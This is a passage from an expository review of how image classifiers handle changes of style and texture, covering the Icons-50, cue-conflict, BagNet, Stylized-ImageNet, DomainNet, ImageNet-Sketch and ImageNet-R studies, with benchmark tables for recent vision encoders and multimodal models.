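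Difficulty alone doesn't make the score that high, though. AlexNet's average error on impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, is 92.3%, yet ResNet-50 scores 83% there. Human accuracy on the restyled images at each severity would show how much of the 92% reflects lost content, but Hendrycks and Dietterich don't report it.

### Limits of the icon test

Shrinking an icon to 32 by 32 pixels blurs small features such as a bird's eye or the laces of a shoe, so the test images are not quite as clean as the definition of surface variation requires. In the other half of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network's robustness to corruption on 32-pixel images did not predict its robustness on larger ones. They didn't check whether the same is true of style.

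This weakens one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparisons. Large DenseNets and ResNeXts did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but the small versions did worse than the small ResNet on Microsoft icons. They concluded that networks that handle corruption better don't necessarily handle new styles better. This may be correct, but the two tests differed in network size, training data and image resolution as well as in the kind of change.

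The style results also come from testing on only one company's icons, Microsoft's. Their thick outlines make them distinctive, and Samsung's or Google's icons might have caused a smaller drop. Researchers in domain generalization, who study how to train on several kinds of data and test on another, usually repeat the experiment with each kind left out in turn. *A Style and Semantic Memory Mechanism for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes this as the standard procedure for PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Doing the same with Icons-50 would have shown how much the result depended on the choice of Microsoft.

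The choice of classes affects the subtype test in a similar way. Icons-50 has a "vehicle" class but also separate classes for "fast train", "boat" and "airplane". If a tram were among the unfamiliar vehicles, a network could reasonably label it "fast train" and be marked wrong. Human scores would show how many of the errors come from ambiguous labels, but the paper gives none for the icons.

The main limitation for the wider question is that these networks learned from icons, not photographs. Their errors on Microsoft's icons show that a network can depend heavily on the drawing styles it was trained on, but not how a network trained on photographs would handle icons, which is closer to the question raised by the work on paintings and sketches. ImageNet-R, a later dataset, directly tests how networks trained on photographs handle renditions.

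The results also don't show which cues the networks relied on, because a change from Apple's style to Microsoft's alters shading, colour, line thickness and sometimes the outline. *Learning from the Tangram to Solve Mini Visual Tasks* (2021) reduced 2,450 of the icons to black-and-white contours, trained an 18-layer ResNet on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was about 85 to 87%, so contours alone are enough to classify most of these icons. But the experiment didn't hold out any company's style, so it doesn't show whether a network limited to contours would be more accurate on an unseen style such as Microsoft's.

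### Replacement by ImageNet-P, and later uses

Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced Icons-50 with a new dataset, ImageNet-P, in the version of the paper published at a conference in 2019, and changed "Surface Variations" in the title to "Perturbations". They also removed the style-transfer and CIFAR-100 tests, but kept the ImageNet-22K test in an appendix headed "A Separate Type of Robustness". The 2019 paper gives no reason for the changes.

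ImageNet-P instead tests whether a network's predictions stay stable under small changes to a photograph. It turns each ImageNet validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the image might slide sideways one pixel at a time, tilt slightly or become a little brighter. The score depends on how often the network's top label changes between frames, whether or not the label is correct. An 18-layer ResNet changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image was gradually rescaled. That is strikingly unstable, but every frame still shows an ordinary photographed object with the same surface.

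The icons stayed available. A copy of the project's download page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists them under the heading "Icons-50 (From an Older Draft)". Researchers have since used them mostly for other purposes.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used Icons-50 to test whether a network can recognise that an image is unlike its training data. One of their networks classified photographed house numbers, so they removed the number icons and treated the rest as anomalies. When the detection threshold was set to catch 95% of the icons, the network also flagged 11.4% of house numbers, the worst result among nine kinds of anomaly. After extra training on a large, varied set of unrelated images, that figure fell to 0.3%. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) also uses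 Icons-50 as a set of anomalies.

This use nearly reverses the original purpose. The 2018 benchmark tests whether a network can recognise a mountain in an unfamiliar style. The anomaly tests instead require a network trained on photographs of scenes, including mountains, to flag a mountain icon as foreign. Both behaviours can be useful, and a single network could in principle do both, but a good anomaly detection score doesn't show whether the network recognised the mountain.

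The icons also appear in robotics research, apparently as a source of outlines. *Dynamics-Guided Diffusion Model for Sensor-less Robot Manipulator Design* (2024), which describes a way to design gripper fingers for objects of different shapes, cites the 2018 benchmark paper. The catalogue record *Icons-50 dataset* (2024), from the German research library TIB, describes the collection as "50 icons with their 2D contours" and lists the robotics paper as the place where the dataset is defined.

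## The cue-conflict experiment and the texture hypothesis, 2018 to 2019

Icons from different companies differ in too many ways at once to show which cue a network relies on. In November 2018, Geirhos and colleagues put only two cues, shape and texture, in conflict by giving a picture of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They recorded what people and networks called each picture. People nearly always answered by shape ("cat"), while networks trained on ImageNet answered by texture ("elephant") more often than by shape. The researchers concluded that these networks classify by local texture rather than global shape, and that a network retrained to use shape becomes more robust.

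The texture hypothesis came from work on noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with one kind of noise beat people on that noise, but a ResNet-50 trained on a different kind, which looks much the same to people, did no better than chance on the first. Geirhos explains in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that an object's shape survives a lot of noise, while even a little noise distorts the local structure of the image. A network that depended on local structure would therefore fail on noise it had not been trained on.

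### The task

More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, but most people shown a German shepherd will just say "dog". For their earlier noise study, Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and the other six are household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). To get a network's answer, the researchers added up its probabilities for the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total. The cue-conflict study kept these categories and the same kind of trial for people.

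1. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to hold the person's gaze.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of random noise replaced it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. A screen with an icon for each category appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the person clicked on one.

The paper's main text gives the image duration as 300 milliseconds, but the stages add up to the stated total of 2,200 milliseconds only if the duration is 200. The short exposure and the noise make the comparison with networks fairer. A standard network processes an image in a single pass from input to output, while the brain also has feedback connections, which need more time to act.

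Participants received neutral instructions to click on the category they believed they had seen, with no mention of shape or texture. They practised beforehand on 320 trials with ordinary photographs, where a low beep marked each wrong answer.

97 people completed 48,560 trials in nine experiments, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. The 30 people who judged cue-conflict images completed 38,400 of these trials. Only ten of the 30 received neutral instructions, so the main human result comes from a small group that gave many answers.

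### Objects and textures on their own

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each category, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The researchers replaced any picture that at least one network got wrong. So if a network fails to name the texture in a mixed image, it can't be because the network didn't recognise the texture picture by itself.

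Texture pictures of animals were easy to find because a close-up of fur or skin is enough. A bottle has no such distinctive surface, so the "bottle" textures show many bottles side by side. These images fit the definition of texture as a repeating pattern, but each small bottle in the pattern has its own outline. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale."

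The researchers also made greyscale, silhouette and edge versions of the 160 objects. People and networks named nearly all the original objects and textures correctly, and did about as well in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. As in the earlier tests on sketches, the networks may have failed because they relied on texture or because the images were unfamiliar.

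### The cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score

The researchers made each cue-conflict image with the slower, iterative form of style transfer, using an object photograph as the content and a texture picture as the style. The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs, but the researchers made only five images for each combination of shape category and texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280, because one person could judge that many in a 47-minute session. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The analysis excludes them, leaving 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

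The score compares how often the answer matches the shape with how often it matches the texture. If Nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and Nₜ the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = Nₛ / (Nₛ + Nₜ)

If a network gives the shape category for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 600, and some other category for the remaining 400, its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. The 400 other answers are left out of the calculation, so a second network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,120 others would also score 25%, although it recognised almost nothing. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this as one of several objections to the test, which they describe as still the de facto standard.

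People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks chose texture more often than shape, though AlexNet did so only by 57 to 43. The human figure varies little from person to person. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, a 2023 paper that uses the same measure, reports 92% to 99% for individual observers.

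Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own copies of three of these networks and also reported how often each network's answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture. The "neither" column gives the remaining share of answers, which matched neither cue.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
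|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

The score leaves out a third or more of the networks' answers. ResNet-50 named the texture in just under half of the images, so "77.9% texture", the complement of its original score, doesn't mean that it classified three-quarters of the elephant-skinned objects as elephants. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out, the score excludes most of a network's mistakes. The copies also scored lower than the originals, AlexNet by almost 15 points, so shape bias can vary between networks of the same design. But all three copies still named the texture more often than the shape, and their scores ranked in the same order as the originals'.

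Geirhos and colleagues also found a texture preference in other networks, including a much deeper one (ResNet-152), a small compressed one (SqueezeNet) and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The preference is therefore not limited to four designs or to networks trained on ImageNet.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture and name the shape answered almost exactly like the neutral group, which suggests that people use shape by default. Those told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, and their median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 for the neutral group. People evidently find it hard to ignore shape, though some textures may also have been hard to recognise in the mixed images.

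In a last control, the researchers combined the cues differently, cutting textures out in the shape of an object, much as Baker and colleagues had done with their golf-ball teapot. The 32 people who saw these images again went by shape. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly than before. Baker and colleagues had also found only a modest preference. One difference between the methods is that a cut-out texture stops at the object's edge, whereas style transfer also spreads it over the background. The strength of the preference therefore depends partly on how the images combine the cues.

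### BagNets: classifying from small patches

Cue-conflict images show what a network does when shape and texture indicate different classes, which rarely happens in photographs. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019), who also worked on the cue-conflict study, tested how well a network can classify ordinary photographs without access to global shape.

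Their networks, called BagNets, limit the receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect a single response. A 3 by 3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so every layer of such filters widens the receptive field. A 1 by 1 filter uses only one position, so it doesn't widen the field. BagNets have nearly the same design as ResNet-50 but replace most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so the receptive field stops growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version.

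1. The network computes 2,048 features for each small patch of the image.
2. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into a score for every class.
3. The network averages these scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average.

Averaging ignores order, so the network has no information about where the patches lie relative to each other. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, a photograph of five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

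With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet validation images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image, the figure was 87.6%. The unrestricted ResNet-50 reaches about 93%, so learning how parts are arranged over larger distances adds only five or six points. This is much stronger evidence than the results from the earlier classifier built on Gram matrices, because that classifier had no such limit on patch size.

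Small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet images, at least by top-5 accuracy, but this doesn't mean that texture is nearly enough, because a patch can also show a local shape or part of another object. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that counted most towards each class, they found local shapes such as beaks for flamingos, as well as printed letters for book jackets and the line where a suit meets a neck for bridegrooms. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence was often not part of the fish but fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

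Ordinary networks do not necessarily work like BagNets, even though they could. Brendel and Bethge compared the two in several ways and found that VGG-16 was the most similar to BagNets. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on photographs scrambled by the texture-synthesis method of Gatys and his colleagues, although people found these images much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also blanked out separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect on a class's score equals the sum of the separate effects if the patches are far enough apart. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

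Deeper networks also coped better when the researchers masked the patches most useful to a BagNet. With 100 small patches masked, about an eighth of the image, VGG-16 gave its original label an average probability of 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the BagNet used to select the patches. ResNet-152 gave its original label an average probability of 0.37 to 0.39. Better networks of the time therefore seem to have used more of the image's large-scale arrangement than VGG-16 did. Conclusions drawn from VGG-16, which had the strongest texture preference in the cue-conflict test, may not fully apply to them.

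Brendel and Bethge argue that a network that has learned to recognize cats by their fur and eyes "will inevitably fail" on cartoon-like images, because these lack the local features it needs. They didn't test this on cartoons.

### Stylized-ImageNet

If local features are enough to classify ImageNet, training on it does little to make a network learn anything more. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which local texture doesn't help predict the label. They used the fast AdaIN method to repaint every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a randomly chosen painting, and kept the original label. Unlike the texture in a cue-conflict image, which comes from a different class, the new texture is unrelated to any class, because a cat is as likely as a truck to receive any given painting's style. *Stylized ImageNet*, Geirhos's page accompanying the code,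 describes the local textures as heavily distorted and the global shapes as "(more or less) intact".

The researchers then trained networks on one set and tested them on both. These are top-5 accuracies.

| Network | Photographs → photographs | Photographs → stylized | Stylized → stylized | Stylized → photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
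| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs has an accuracy of 92.9% on photographs but only 16.4% on stylized images. Some stylized images may have lost too much content for any network to label, but this can't account for most of the drop, because the same architecture reaches 79.0% on stylized images when trained on them. The network trained on photographs therefore fails to use information that the stylized images still contain.

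Transfer in the other direction works far better. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images scores 82.6% on photographs, higher than its score on stylized images. What it learned without reliable textures evidently applies to objects with their normal textures. However, Geirhos and colleagues started from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet because this gave better results, so some of the 82.6% could come from the earlier training. That contribution is probably small, because BagNet-9 was also pretrained on ImageNet, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 70.0% to 10.9% when it was retrained on stylized images.

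BagNets, which classify images from small patches, provide a check on whether Stylized-ImageNet removes texture as a useful cue. If textures in the stylized images still identified the class, a BagNet could learn them. With 9-pixel patches, accuracy is 70.0% on photographs but only 10.0% on stylized images, even after training on them. Accuracy on stylized images rises steeply with patch size, so a network has to combine information over larger areas to do well. It does not necessarily need an object's whole outline, since BagNet-33 labels nearly half the stylized images correctly from patches that could hold an eye or a wheel hub.

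### What retraining changed

Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's architecture was the same in both cases, so the texture preference must come largely from the training images. In Quanta Magazine, Kriegeskorte calls it surprising that networks can combine local features into global shapes but don't automatically do so when trained on standard images.

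The rise to 81% is less clear as a measure of how the network classifies objects in general. Style transfer produced both the training images and the cue-conflict images, although by different algorithms, so the network might have learned to ignore the surfaces that style transfer creates rather than texture itself. The cut-out textures are a partial check because they involve no style transfer. On these, the retrained network still chose the shape more often than the original network did, so the change isn't limited to style-transferred images.

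To look for practical benefits, Geirhos and colleagues tested the retrained network on eight kinds of distortion from their earlier work, including noise, low contrast and several ways of scrambling an image. It was a few percentage points less accurate than the original network on undistorted images, but more accurate under almost all of the distortions. It approached human accuracy on distorted images without having trained on any of these distortions.

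The exception was blur, which made the retrained network fail sooner than the original. A preference for shape alone does not easily explain this, because moderate blur removes fine texture but leaves the general outline, so a network that relies on the outline should tolerate it well. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the retrained network depends on sharp edges. If so, part of the measured preference for shape is a preference for sharp contours.

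They also trained ResNet-50 on photographs and stylized images together, and then trained one such network further on photographs alone. The next table compares the four versions. The detection column gives mean average precision (out of 100) on Pascal VOC, a standard test in which a system must draw a box around each object and name it. The last column gives the corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

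| Training images | ImageNet top-1 | Object detection | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7% |
| Stylized only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3% |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3% |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8% |

The best detection score was 4.4 points above the original. Geirhos and colleagues expected detection to improve because a bounding box has to fit the whole object, not just a patch of its surface. Joint training also lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, all except zoom blur and brightening.

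But the network with the 81% shape bias, in the second row, gained nothing on either measure. Its overall corruption error averages out large changes in both directions. It did 8 to 11 points better than the original on the three kinds of noise, but 14 points worse on defocus blur, 11 on zoom blur, 12 on JPEG compression and 22 on brightening. Some of these losses reflect its lower accuracy on clean photographs. The benefits the study reports for detection and for ImageNet-C as a whole come from the networks trained on both kinds of image.

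The last two rows are also hard to explain with a single cause. Further training on photographs raised the detection score from 74.0 to 75.1 but undid more than half of the improvement in corruption error. If both gains came from a stronger preference for shape, they should have risen or fallen together.

### Preference, dependence and robustness

The study's full title makes two claims: that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, and that strengthening their shape bias makes them more accurate and more robust. Its text adds a stronger one, that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". The experiments support these three claims to different degrees.

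The best-supported claim is that networks trained on photographs tend to classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape. Every ImageNet-trained network in the style-transfer test showed this bias, and Hermann and colleagues found it again in networks they trained themselves. The bias was weaker on cut-out textures, which gives more reason to doubt its size than its existence.

A separate claim is that networks depend on texture to recognise ordinary photographs. A conflict test can't establish this, because a photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur. A network could use both cues there and still classify by texture when they conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) bases its challenge to the texture hypothesis on this distinction.

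The fall in accuracy to 16.4% on stylized images is better evidence that the network depends on texture, because these images contain no competing class. But it shows only that the network needs something that style transfer destroys, and style transfer changes colours and breaks up small contours as well as textures. The BagNet results are similarly limited, since they show that a network can classify photographs from local features but not how many of those features are textures.

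The remaining claim is that a stronger shape bias causes greater robustness. In the study, training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings increased both shape bias and robustness to several distortions, but this doesn't show whether one caused the other. Repainting also makes the training images much more varied, which could improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, later argued for this explanation.

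Nearly all the robustness tests in the 2018 study used corruptions such as noise and blur, not changes of surface. If networks fail on embroideries because they rely on texture, a network with a strong shape bias should do clearly better on them. Testing this prediction required large collections of human-made drawings, toys and sculptures, with labels that matched ImageNet's.

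## Test sets of drawings, paintings and other renditions, from 2019

ImageNet-Sketch (2019) and ImageNet-R (2020) are large collections of drawings, toys and other renditions with labels that match ImageNet's, so researchers can test any ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it. Two related collections, PACS and DomainNet, have their own lists of classes and sort their images by style. In 2020, a standard ResNet-50 got 63.9% of ImageNet-R images wrong. The best encoders of 2025 get about 3.5% wrong, though they were trained on very different data.

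### PACS and DomainNet

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built PACS because earlier benchmarks only compared photographs that differed in camera or collection method, and deep networks already handled much of that difference. They also argued that photographs were the wrong test case, since people can collect more photographs, while a particular style of art may offer only a few examples. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

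*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) lists baseline results for an AlexNet trained on three of the four PACS styles and tested on the fourth. The network scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on art paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54% on sketches. It had an advantage on photographs because it had already trained on ImageNet. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

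DomainNet is about sixty times larger. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected images of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clipart, infographics and quick drawings. For five of the styles, they found 1.2 million images by typing queries such as "aeroplane painting" into image search engines. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing the wrong ones. Two annotators checked each image and kept it only if both accepted it. About 423,500 images remained, roughly a third. The other 172,500 are quick drawings by players of the online game Quick, Draw!, which Peng and his colleagues redrew from the recorded pen strokes. The total is about 596,000. The paper's comparison of datasets lists 569,010, apparently with two digits swapped, and *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*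 (2020) gives 596,010.

DomainNet separates its images by style, so it shows which styles are hardest for classifiers. These are AlexNet's accuracies after training on DomainNet's photographs and after training on the style used in the test.

| Test style | Trained on photographs | Trained on the test style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 72.8% | 72.8% | 0 |
| Paintings | 33.9% | 57.6% | 23.7 |
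| Clipart | 36.9% | 65.5% | 28.6 |
| Sketches | 23.1% | 56.3% | 33.2 |
| Infographics | 10.2% | 27.7% | 17.5 |
| Quick drawings | 4.9% | 68.0% | 63.1 |

The last column helps to separate hard styles from merely unfamiliar ones. Infographics are hard for AlexNet whatever it trains on. Quick drawings are nearly as easy as photographs when the network has trained on the same style, but a network trained on photographs gets 95% of quick drawings wrong. The comparison is imperfect because DomainNet has about 500 photographs and 500 quick drawings per class but only about 150 clipart images. With more clipart to train on, the 65.5% accuracy on clipart would probably be higher.

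Except for infographics, the loss grows as the pictures keep less of a photograph's colour and detail. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) notes that paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, while sketches and quick drawings are mostly grey. But colour and detail can't fully explain the loss, because training on one kind of line drawing helped little with another. An AlexNet trained on DomainNet's sketches labelled only 11.8% of the quick drawings correctly.

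Peng and his co-authors trained several methods on paintings and tested them on photographs, raising the number of classes from 20 to 345. All the methods did well with few classes and got worse as classes were added, some much faster than others. A high score on PACS, which has few classes, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a realistic list of objects.

### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues wanted a sketch test set as large as ImageNet's validation set, since the biggest sketch collections they knew of had 125 and 345 classes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and downloaded 100 images. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 images per class and, where fewer remained, made up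 the shortfall with flipped and rotated copies. The released set has 50,889 images, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

AlexNet labelled 12.0% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The right label was among its top five guesses for 24.8% of the sketches. Its 12.0% accuracy is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but very poor for pictures that people can mostly name.

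Wang and his co-authors looked at sketches that AlexNet mislabelled but that a version retrained to depend less on small patches got right. AlexNet labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin, an Afghan hound as a mop and a picture of red wine as a goblet. They suggest that AlexNet relied on one part of each picture, such as the curve of the stethoscope or the frame under the tricycle's seat. The retrained network also made mistakes, such as labelling three keyboards "crossword puzzle", two of which had keys missing.

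These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of error is, but they complicate the texture hypothesis a little. The hound's drawn fur is a texture, but a hook and a safety pin have hardly any texture, and the network seems to have matched short stretches of contour. That looks more like reliance on local shape, as with the straight-edged bear that VGG-19 labelled a warplane. The wine example is barely a mistake, since Wang and his co-authors concede that part of a goblet is in the picture.

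The retrained network scored only 13.1% overall, one point more than AlexNet, but the two networks correctly classified rather different sketches. Both were right on 5,025 sketches, AlexNet alone on 1,098, and the retrained network alone on 1,617. Classifiers with nearly the same score can evidently use different cues.

### How ImageNet-R was built

Hendrycks and colleagues assembled ImageNet-R (short for ImageNet-Renditions), a test set of 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes.

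1. They searched mainly on Flickr for an object's name together with a kind of rendition, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other search terms included "art", "graffiti", "embroidery", "graphics", "origami", "painting", "pattern", "plastic object", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game".
2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the images that really were renditions of the named object.
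3. Graduate students went through the remaining images by hand. They checked that each label was right and that no image needed more than one.
4. The researchers added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they say Wang's group had collected incorrectly.

The test set has only 200 classes for several reasons besides the difficulty of telling drawings of terriers apart. Some objects are much more popular with artists than others, so renditions of strawberries were easier to find than renditions of radiators. A handful of classes, such as "triceratops", already contain many renditions in ImageNet, so they would not test an unfamiliar style. Using fewer, more distinct classes also makes labels more reliable and errors more serious and informative, such as mistaking a lighthouse for a strawberry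 rather than one small terrier for another.

Steven Basart, who worked on the dataset, wrote that it "emphasizes shape over texture" (Basart, 2021, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*). That description fits an embroidery or a tattoo copied from a photograph, but many of the renditions change shape as well. Cartoonists exaggerate, toymakers shorten legs and enlarge heads, and origami replaces curves with straight folds. A network could fail on these renditions because of the changed texture or the changed shape. The main results average over all the kinds of rendition, so they don't show whether tattoos are harder than toys.

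ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so high scores on both sets are not fully independent evidence that a model handles renditions well.

### Comparing the same 200 classes

An ImageNet classifier scores 1,000 labels, and ImageNet-R uses only 200 of them. A fair test ignores the other 800. If s(x, c) is the score for class c on image x, and C is the set of 200 classes, the prediction is

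ŷ = argmax s(x, c), taken over the classes c in C

Suppose a classifier gives a cartoon lighthouse a score of 5.1 for a class outside the 200, 4.8 for "lighthouse" and 3.0 for "strawberry". Its prediction is wrong if all 1,000 labels are allowed but right if only the 200 are, because "lighthouse" then has the highest score.

Restricting the labels makes the task easier, so the photographs used for comparison need the same restriction. ImageNet-200 consists of the ordinary validation photographs from the same 200 classes. ResNet-50's error rises from 7.9% on ImageNet-200 to 63.9% on ImageNet-R, an increase of 56 points. Its error on the full validation set, with all 1,000 labels, is 23.9%, so using that set for comparison would understate the increase as 40 points.

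The two sets also differ in backgrounds and composition, so the manner of depiction does not account for all of the 56 points. The students' check is limited too, because confirming that a picture shows a lighthouse is easier than naming the object without a hint. Still, people seem very unlikely to get anywhere near 64% of these pictures wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that a larger network helped somewhat, but ResNet-152 still had an error of 58.7% on the renditions, compared with 6.8% on the photographs. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images, hardly helped, with an error of 62.8%. Training with their best combination of image alterations gave an error of 53.2%.

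### Vision encoders in 2025 and 2026

Most of the high scores since then come from encoders trained on images and captions from the web, beginning with OpenAI's CLIP in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a lighthouse". Training brings the lists for matching images and captions close together. To classify a picture, the evaluator writes a phrase for each class, and the model's prediction is the class whose phrase has the list closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

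In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare their own family of encoders, from Meta, with Google's SigLIP 2 and CoCa. The table also includes a CLIP encoder tested in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). All scores are zero-shot top-1 accuracies.

| Encoder | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
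| CLIP, base size | 66.7% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 78.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5% | 95.2% | 73.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |

The photograph column uses all 1,000 classes and the ImageNet-R column uses 200, so the two can't be compared without an ImageNet-200 score. Every encoder here scores higher on ImageNet-R than on photographs, but drawings are probably not easier for them to classify.

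ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so a model's accuracy on sketches can be compared directly with its accuracy on photographs. AlexNet's accuracy was 44.5 points lower on sketches, while the largest Perception Encoder's is only 8.9 points lower. These encoders were very likely trained on many drawings, so the result shows that they can recognise sketches but is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a style absent from their training data.

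ImageNet-R no longer separates the best encoders. The top three scores lie within 0.1 points of each other, or 30 pictures, and the sampling error of a single score is also about 0.1 points. Small choices in the evaluation can easily change a score by more than that. *MoE-ViE* (2026), for instance, tests its encoder with and without cropping the image to its centre and reports the higher score.

The sets remain useful for comparing smaller encoders. At base size, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder score almost the same on photographs, but SigLIP 2 leads by 3.0 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, which a test on photographs alone would not show. Its lead on ImageNet-Sketch shrinks to 2.1 points for the large versions and 0.9 for the largest.

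The study of CLIP tests more than 20 methods that adjust a model's predictions using the unlabelled test images. Applied to the same base-size CLIP model, these methods score between 71.7% and 79.3% on ImageNet-R, and between 35.8% and 52.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Some score lower than the unadjusted model, and none comes close to a newer encoder of similar size.

The best encoders seem to have more room to improve on ImageNet-Sketch, where they still misclassify about 23% of images. It is unclear how many of those images they could ever classify correctly, because some sketches lack the detail needed to identify ImageNet's narrower classes and some labels are wrong.

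### General multimodal models

General multimodal models such as GPT-4o take images and text as input and answer in text. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, gave several of these models the list of possible classes and asked them to label images, usually in batches. For comparison, they also ran OpenCLIP H, an openly available CLIP-type encoder.

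| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

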